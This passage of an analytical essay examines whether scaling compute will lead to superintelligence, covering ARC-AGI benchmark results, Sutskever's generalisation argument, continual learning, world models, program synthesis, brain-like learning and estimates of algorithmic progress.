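The 99.9% score is more informative about whether the model can learn something new. The people who took the test kept their memories between moves, and it is reasonable to let the model do the same. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result with the Standard harness. It could evidently work out the games, and it seems to have lost most of its points in the Standard harness because it failed to keep track of what it had already found. But memory accounts for only part of the improvement,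 since Sol scored just 38.3% on the public games in July with similar settings.

| Test | Released | Average person | Best AI near release | Best AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64–76% | 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 60% | under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | about 48% | about 0.5% | 100% with an adapter, 81.2% without |

The gap between harnesses persisted for the rest of the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% with it and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

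ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is the best evidence so far against the view that models can't learn efficiently from new experience. But Chollet's measure of intelligence also accounts for prior knowledge, and outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra was trained on. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

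### What beat the tests

Larger pretraining runs alone did not beat ARC-AGI-1. Scores jumped with RL and long reasoning, then rose further with more inference compute. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) highlighted "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. These results support the broad claim, which covers RL and inference compute, but they do not support the narrow claim.

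Engineering for the test also played a part, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general ability. This is clearest in the smallest systems. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of GPT-3, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and they report that it scored 13.3% on the public puzzles at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent each.

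The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report a score of 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing its weights. ARC Prize has not verified this score. The team also reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result, and anyone designing a harness can study the public games. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 contest on the hidden games with 72.56%, told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-built tools made its results worse.

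OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to pretraining, RL and alignment research together but doesn't separate their contributions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from compute.

### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever made the best-known version of the objection in November 2025, before any of the ARC-AGI-3 results, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He began by pointing out that models do very well on hard tests but have a much smaller economic effect than their scores would suggest. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

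He offered two explanations. The first is that RL may make models too single-minded. The second is that pretraining uses all available data, but people have to choose the tasks for RL, and they tend to choose ones that resemble the published tests. If the models also generalise poorly, they will do better on those tests than in actual use.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, but to a greater degree, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

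Sutskever thinks part of people's advantage is a good value function, which estimates along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until a program grades the result. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people, and mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. He doesn't think value functions are the whole answer, though, because developers could achieve the same results without them, only more slowly. He considers the fundamental problem to be that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which is why he expects that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything.

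Three days after his interview with Patel, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). The clarification makes his view more plausible but harder to test. He declined to tell Patel what he thinks the missing principle is, so a new benchmark record can't show that he was wrong.

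His example of the two bugs is now dated. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on jobs from hacking a keyboard to starting a business. He reports in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors. The comparison with students holds up better, since proofs of famous conjectures are to be expected from a system with unlimited practice in mathematics. Patel raised the possibility that developers could keep adding practice in other fields until the models are good at everything that matters. This might produce a very capable workforce without improving the models' ability to generalise, and it would not help in a field so new that nobody has written the exercises.

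### How much data a person needs

A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because its training data also covered law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. Researchers in the annual BabyLM contest have trained small models on at most 100 million words. The best ones come close to much larger models on tests of grammar, but they contain far less knowledge.

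Children also learn from what they see, but sight can't explain how they learn language from far fewer words than models need. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. By this measure people are not sample-efficient. But most of what the eye receives is repetition, and children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of it.

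A more common reply is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for people. A newborn inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts from random numbers. Amodei made a version of this argument to Patel in February 2026, placing pretraining somewhere between evolution and the learning of a single lifetime. If he is right, the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model learning a new task, for which the model may need only a few examples in its prompt.

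Sutskever accepts that inherited knowledge helps explain why people learn quickly when a task depends on sight and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they could already recognise cars at five. But mathematics and programming did not exist for nearly all of human evolution. If people learn these quickly too, he argues, they probably have a better method of learning than models do, and not just better inherited knowledge. The argument is suggestive, but mathematics may draw on older abilities to deal with space, quantity and language, which evolution had plenty of time to shape.

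The size of the genome partly supports Sutskever. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, while the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model fill about 800 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a pretrained network, though it could have passed on a compact recipe for learning and a set of drives. The missing piece may be small, even though evolution needed an enormous search to find it. Sutskever also acknowledges that biological neurons may do more computation than people assume, in which case even the right recipe would need more compute than the brain's size suggests.

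Research can improve sample efficiency. DeepMind's early Atari player needed about 900 hours of play on each game. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues roughly matched it with two hours, a 500-fold reduction in data, mostly by having the network learn a model of the game and use it to plan. A reduction that large in a setting as simple as Atari does not guarantee the same for language, where Kim and colleagues estimated about a fivefold reduction.

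### Learning after training ends

Patel thinks the lack of continual learning is the main reason models have not replaced more office workers. In a 2025 essay he imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student to read before playing. Patel argues that no set of notes would be good enough. Sutskever also treats continual learning as central. He says that a human being "is not an AGI", because people lack most knowledge and pick it up as they need it, and he pictures a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who can learn any job.

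The obvious way to make a model learn on the job is to keep adjusting its weights, but this makes it forget. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the effect in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to a number. When they went on to train it only on adding two, it soon lost the first skill. The cause lies in the training method. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the error on old and new material, which give the direction in which each weight would have to move to increase that error. One training step of size η on the new material changes the error on the old by about

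ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Training on a new task also improves an old skill if the gradients for the two tasks point in broadly the same direction. If the gradients conflict, meaning their dot product is negative, error on the old task rises. The new data doesn't correct this because it no longer includes the old tasks. Pretraining avoids the problem by shuffling the corpus so that every batch contains a mix of material, whereas experience at work comes one project after another.

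In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it is taught new facts. Its score on a set of general questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71% with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. They then added a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned as many new facts, and its score fell by 11%. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that RL also causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on a new task. These experiments are small and use short sequences of new material, but they suggest that ordinary research can reduce forgetting.

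Companies have so far relied on substitutes that don't change the model's weights. The simplest is a long context, which lets the model keep the whole history of a job in its input and learn from it while answering. Google tested this in 2024 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in such tests comes from the translated sentences and very little from the explanations of grammar. The model learned from examples but made poor use of explicit instruction of the kind in Marcus's schmister example.

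A model's context window can also hold only a limited amount of text. Someone who listens to speech at 150 words a minute through a working year of 2,000 hours hears 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens. A window of a million tokens holds about two weeks of that. OpenAI adds that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. Developers therefore use compaction, have the model write notes to a file, or store everything and let the model search it (retrieval). ARC-AGI-3 is one of the better tests of these methods, since a player has to learn each game from scratch. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers in the 2026 contest. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

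Code may also store skill better than notes do. When ARC Prize let Astra write programs, Astra tackled a maze game with guards by writing one program for navigation, then one for combat and one for predicting patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened. A later copy of Astra could run those programs without practice, whereas Patel's saxophone students could not play from their notes alone. This works for skills that someone can write down as a procedure, but it is harder to write down how to judge whether a client is unhappy or which of ten research ideas deserves a month's work.

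A company can also train the next version of a model on the combined work records of many copies. This avoids most of the forgetting because the company can shuffle the records like any other training data. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model whose copies learned every job at once, and pooled what they had learned, would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own design. People can't merge their minds in this way. The company would need its customers' permission to use the records, and a way to tell good work from bad in jobs where the results take months to appear.

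## 2025–2026: research programmes built on other methods

In a survey published in March 2025, 76% of the AI researchers who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield even AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey for a report by 24 senior researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 participants, two thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

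That percentage may not represent the views of all 475 respondents. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. "Current AI approaches" could also mean either pretraining alone or pretraining with RL. The society prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and none had proved a famous conjecture.

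The survey asked about AGI, so it bears only partly on superintelligence. Anyone who thinks scaling will fall short of AGI presumably thinks scaling alone will also fall short of superintelligence. But a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still agreed with Genewein and colleagues that scaling might turn an AGI built in some other way into a superintelligence. The survey result is therefore evidence of opposition to the broad claim, but it has no bearing on the indirect claim that scaled systems will find the missing ideas themselves.

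According to The Decoder's summary, the panel's list of missing capabilities includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and a grasp of physical reality. Several well-known researchers have since founded companies to develop one or more of these.

### World models

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He thinks language models lack any grounding in the physical world, and told a lecture audience that they are "completely helpless" there (Fortune, 2026). He grants that they are useful for writing code, but told Wired that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

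His alternative is a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to the agent's actions. Fortune traces much of the current work to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an agent entirely inside its own learned simulation of a simple shooting game. LeCun set out a more general design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An encoder turns what the agent sees into a list of numbers, called a representation. The agent considers a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the representation that would result, and a cost module scores it. The agent adjusts the actions until the predicted cost is low, carries out the first, and plans again.

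Training such a model to predict raw video is difficult because the future is uncertain. If a ball rolls left half the time and right half the time, the prediction with the smallest average pixel error shows a faint ball in both places. A language model avoids this by giving a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame. LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of the missing part instead of its pixels:

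error = D( Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z) )

Here x is the part given to the model, y is the part it has to predict, z stands for whatever x leaves undetermined, and D measures distance. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf in the wind. However, it could also discard all information, since giving the same output for every input makes the error zero. Researchers prevent this collapse by computing Enc(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or by penalising representations that vary too little.

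The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. They trained a billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of internet video, then added a predictor trained on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The system plans by searching for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal photograph. In two laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15%. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a system that generated video of each possible outcome.

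The robot data was important because, as the AAAI panel notes in its chapter on embodied AI, passive watching doesn't teach an agent how to act. The agent sees what tends to follow what but can't test what causes it. V-JEPA 2 needed very little robot data, but the team also had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps for the longer tasks and try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

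LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had no product or research results of its own yet, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The closest related work was VL-JEPA, a model for describing images and video that LeCun and some of his future colleagues had published in December 2025. VL-JEPA has 1.6 billion parameters and matched the best models of about 2 billion while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a useful saving, though the comparison is with small models.

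Evidence since then has been mixed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA training target but found that current models remain brittle. The forecasting company FutureSearch ranked AMI last among the new research companies on every measure it used, and noted that LeCun has indicated AMI may not have a product for about five years. Its author concedes that the ranking may mainly reflect his own belief in language models.

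Critics can also cite a failed prediction by LeCun. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models released within about a year answered such questions correctly. Video generators have also weakened the case against predicting pixels, because they sample one possible future instead of averaging many into a blur. JEPA's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation, which matters for robots that have to act quickly. Even in robotics, it has strong competition from systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, which start from a model trained on text and images and tune it to output movements.

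No JEPA system has come close to language models on general tasks such as programming, mathematics or answering questions. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about video only after the team connected it to a language model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still called language models a dead end in July 2026. His company, AMI, takes a milder position and now presents world models as a complement to language models (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*).

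World models would not replace scaling. Assran and colleagues gained about four percentage points in average accuracy on video and image tests by using more data, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution. Large labs could also adopt the method easily, because Meta released its world model, V-JEPA 2, openly, and Google and Nvidia have their own world models, although these generate video.

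### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton argue that the main limit on present models is that they learn from people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that developers will soon have used up the best human data, and that some important discoveries lie beyond anything people have written. For example, a system trained to imitate human reasoning a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of gods, while one trained three hundred years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved from one explanation to the next by making predictions, testing them in the world and discarding what failed. A system trained only on the text of its time would be stuck with that period's mistakes.

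"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes agents that live in a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, act on the world through more than text, and receive rewards from measured results instead of human opinions. If a user asked a health agent to improve their fitness, for example, a network would turn the request into a reward based on signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and would adjust the reward if the user was unhappy with the results. The agent would also learn to plan with a world model, so this programme overlaps with LeCun's.

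AlphaZero is the precedent. It starts with only the rules of a game and a network that gives, for each position, a probability p(a) for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. A search explores future positions and produces a better set of move probabilities π(a). After the game, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result. The first term makes the value more accurate, and the second makes the network choose what the search would have chosen. The next search then starts from a stronger network, and the cycle repeats. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, it won 155 and lost six.

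In a more directly relevant experiment with the system's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained one network on expert human games of Go and another by self-play. The first predicted human moves better, but the second beat it within a day, so learning to play like people from human data did not produce the best Go play.

This success is hard to extend outside games. A game of chess always ends with a clear result, and an opponent of equal strength is always available. An agent learning to use a computer from nothing would have to type something useful by chance. Choosing at random from about 100 symbols, it would produce a given 20-character command about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Attempts in the real world are also slow. At an hour each, 44 million of them would take about 5,000 years.

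Pretraining on human text is the usual way around this. Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which generated 100 million proofs through RL after training on about 100,000 written by people. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and DeepMind's combined entry scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal. But AlphaProof's network was first pretrained on code and mathematical text, so its results support adding experience to human data much more strongly than they support leaving human data out.

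Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised about $1.1 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience, without human data. It has not shown a system that performs nearly as well as language models on general tasks.

If the method works, it will need a great deal of compute, because the agent has to produce all its own data. It therefore also relies on scaling, but of a different kind of training, which is consistent with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. The large labs have already adopted the less radical version, RL on top of a pretrained model. They don't train agents from scratch or let a model keep learning for months after release. Only training from scratch would require them to give up pretraining, and there is little evidence so far that giving it up would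 help.

### Program synthesis and hybrids

In January 2025, François Chollet, who had left Google, founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Chollet thinks present models are good at recognising patterns but weak at combining what they know into new procedures. Ndea's method is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns example inputs into the matching outputs. Two or three examples can be enough, because few short programs will fit them all by accident. Training a neural network to do the same job usually takes thousands of examples.

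The difficulty is the size of the search. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step programs. Chollet wants to use a neural network to suggest promising operations, much as a chess player considers only a few moves. If the network narrows the choice to five at each step, about 10 million programs remain, which an ordinary computer can test. Ndea has disclosed little about its funding or results.

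The best public results in program synthesis have come from using language models to guide the search. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than GPT-4o could solve directly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version, and builds on the ones that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Program synthesis therefore still depends on large models, since better language models make better suggestions. The large labs already use the technique wherever a program can score the results.

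Very small recursive models are a more serious challenge to the idea that reasoning requires scale. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes a model with 7 million parameters and two layers. The model keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, both stored as numbers. It updates the scratchpad six times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the scratchpad to revise the draft, and can repeat this cycle many times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than most large language models at the time. Adding rounds of revision was a better use of compute than adding parameters. Doubling the number of layers made the model worse at hard Sudoku puzzles, apparently because the larger network memorised its small training set.

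But the model can only solve the type of puzzle it was trained on. For ARC, the training set also included the example pairs from the test puzzles, along with about a thousand altered copies of each, made by rotating the grids and swapping colours. The model could not attempt a new puzzle without further training. ARC Prize tested a similar model from the company Sapient in 2025 and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in the same training loop. Most of the benefit seems to come from repeated revision, which large models can also do.

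Researchers with a background in logic want a more thorough combination. Of those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, told Brodsky that a language model could generate an answer and a symbolic component could check that it makes logical sense. She pointed out that models that solved Olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic.

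The mathematical proofs of 2026 partly support her view, since neural networks found them and Lean, a symbolic program, confirmed them. But Lean is a checker that people wrote years earlier, and it's hard to see how it could count as half of the reasoning. Most problems outside mathematics and code can't be stated in a formal language.

### Brain-like learning and learners that need less data

The brain is the only known system that learns as efficiently as these researchers would like. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, has developed the most detailed account of how a machine might imitate it, beginning with his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. One, which makes up about 96% of its volume and includes the cortex, starts with almost no useful information and learns from scratch. The other, mainly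 the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions and determines what counts as good or bad.

In his account, the cortex produces a thought, such as going to the kitchen for some bread. Other learned circuits predict how the innate part would react to what follows, for instance whether eating is likely. The innate part uses those predictions, along with signals such as hunger, to approve or reject the thought. If it approves, the thought stays and leads to action; otherwise the cortex produces another. When the actual result differs from the prediction, the error adjusts both the predictions and the tendency to have such thoughts, and this learning never stops. The process is a form of RL with a world model, and it supplies the feedback along the way that Sutskever thinks present models lack.

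Byrnes's main evidence that the cortex learns from scratch is that its structure is similar throughout and its regions can take on different functions. In people blind from birth, the area that normally handles vision responds to Braille and speech. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the hearing area, that area developed responses like those of visual cortex. If one learning method can handle vision, language and mathematics, researchers should be able to copy it without copying a whole brain. Neuroscientists can object that regions of the cortex differ in their layers, cell types and connections, and that those differences may encode a lot of evolved knowledge.

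He also thinks such a method would need surprisingly little compute. He thinks 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what a good graphics card can do, is probably enough for human-level intelligence. At that rate, a system learning from birth to age 13 would use about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the largest known training run. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he guesses that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

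Nobody knows the cortex's learning algorithm. Numenta, a company founded in 2005 to reverse-engineer the cortex, has produced interesting theories but nothing competitive with mainstream AI, and Byrnes has no working system to show. If the hardware has been cheap for years, one might also expect some university group to have found the method by now. Byrnes can reply that a simple idea may still be hard to find. That is true, but then the argument provides almost no basis for predicting when someone will find it.

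Brain-like AI would depend less on scale than any other programme here, at least until it worked. Its developers could then run it faster, make it larger and copy it. A large lab that learned the method could do this sooner than anyone else, though by Byrnes's figures a small group could start without a large lab's computers.

Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on far less data, but without trying to copy the brain. It raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a reported valuation of $6 billion, four times its value nine months earlier, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. Asher Spector, one of the founders, has said that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy. The reasoning is that most jobs produce too few examples to train a current model. However, the company's published technical work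 is mainly software that reduces idle time on graphics chips, which would help anyone who trains models.

Noeri, which two Stanford professors launched with $110 million, works on learning after deployment. Its system analyses a company's data, then changes the instructions, tools and choice of model for each task, and sometimes the model's weights. A person approves each change. This is a more modest aim than human-like continual learning. The system builds on existing models, including closed ones, so it should improve as other companies scale their models.

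Safe Superintelligence is the best funded of these companies and the hardest to assess. Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in 2024 and raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025. He has said publicly that he thinks reliable generalisation is missing, but not how he hopes to achieve it. He planned to release nothing before superintelligence, but has since become more open to releasing systems gradually so that they can learn from use. The company has published no method or results, so investors are relying on his judgement, which was very good on deep learning and on scaling GPT models.

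### Whether the large labs would take these methods over

The five companies whose funding totals are public (AMI, Ineffable Intelligence, Safe Superintelligence, Flapping Airplanes and Noeri) have together raised about $6.4 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The five companies cannot compete on the size of their training runs, but they don't need to at first. Google's researchers developed the transformer in 2017 with experiments on a handful of chips, and the first large neural network to win an image-recognition contest, in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards.

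The large labs have less reason to look for a completely different method. Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. He said they know that more data and compute will get them something, whereas nobody can promise that a group of researchers will come up with an idea. The new companies also have trouble showing progress to customers. World models attract venture capital even though their near-term uses are less clear than those of AI coding tools, according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

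Once a method visibly works, however, it is hard to stop the large labs from adopting it. OpenAI was the first to scale the transformer to the size of GPT-3, though it had not invented the architecture, and DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1. Most of the programmes here also run on ordinary AI chips, so a lab could switch methods and keep its data centres. It might lose some of its spending on collecting text, but it would have far more compute than the inventors to scale the new method.

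How much difference that would make depends on whether the method steepens the learning curve, which none of the architectures that Hestness and colleagues compared in 2017 did. A steeper curve would increase the method's advantage with every increase in data and could justify abandoning pretraining, whereas only lowering the curve would be one more algorithmic gain. The new companies could test this with little compute by training small models on several amounts of data and comparing the slopes with those of ordinary transformers on the same tasks.

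## 2025–2026: how much progress came from compute, and how the labs divide their effort

Over the past decade, developers kept changing their methods as they added compute. Between GPT-3 and the models of 2026, they changed the balance of parameters and data, the way they filter text, and most of what happens after pretraining. People who say that scaling alone will lead to superintelligence usually point to the past decade's progress, but if those changes produced most of it, it is weak evidence for what compute can do by itself.

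### Measuring the contribution of methods

Researchers measure how much methods have improved by comparing the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in successive years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. From that gap, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates that each year a developer needs only a half to a fifth as much compute to reach the same score.

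The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token becomes more valuable each year:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

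Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, so methods improved 2.8-fold a year. The confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one numerical scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Genewein and colleagues give the resulting estimate as about sixfold a year. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Over five years, a 2.8-fold annual gain is equivalent to about 170 times as much compute, a sixfold gain to about 7,800 times, and a 16-fold gain to about a million times.

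Part of the difference comes from the choice of test. Models get better at predicting Wikipedia as a by-product of general training, whereas developers can collect data that closely resembles a benchmark. In an estimate based on benchmarks, the resulting rise in scores counts as an improvement in method, even if the model has improved less at other work.

The highest estimates also measure how little compute developers need to catch up. Once a large model reaches some score, others can get close to it by training a smaller model on the large one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. The saving looks enormous because the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the large one. But developers can't distil a superintelligence until one exists, so these estimates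 have little bearing on how soon the first could arrive.

All the estimates are based on limited data. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, writes in the Epoch AI article that the published ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He also concedes that the 2024 study wrongly assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Unlike the published estimates, his guess fully includes post-training.

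### Better data

Model designs have changed too little to easily explain a tenfold yearly improvement. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, yet both are transformers that differ mainly in details. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the gain came from the training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter text heavily, add synthetic text to teach the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data.

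In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment using a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The team trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

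Using the newest recipe on the newest text saved 1.57-fold in compute a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the two savings had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. The team describes the gains as mostly independent because adding up the separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, but the compute savings overlap a great deal.

The balance may also differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb a lot more mediocre text. The experiment also could not measure what the team considers the main value of better recipes, which is making larger runs possible. Without improvements in stability and memory use, a run on 100,000 chips might fail.

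### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods help more when a developer has more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two in compute. The team then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, by training models of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. Removing all the later improvements from the transformer at once hardly changed how fast its loss fell with compute.

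The transformer therefore made the curve steeper, unlike the better architectures that Hestness and colleagues compared in 2017. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the fits imply that all the changes since 2012 together reduced the compute needed 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from two changes, the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes together might reduce the compute needed only about 20-fold.

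Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view that the gains come mostly from many small changes adding up. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more direct evidence about architecture, but they did not test changes in data, where small improvements may well have accumulated.

### Why the shares can't be separated

Suppose a lab moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations to a transformer trained with 10²². The fitted loss, above the floor that no model can beat, is 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM and 86.2/C^0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two equal gives the extra compute that an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C operations:

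C_LSTM / C = C^0.388 / 10^5.03

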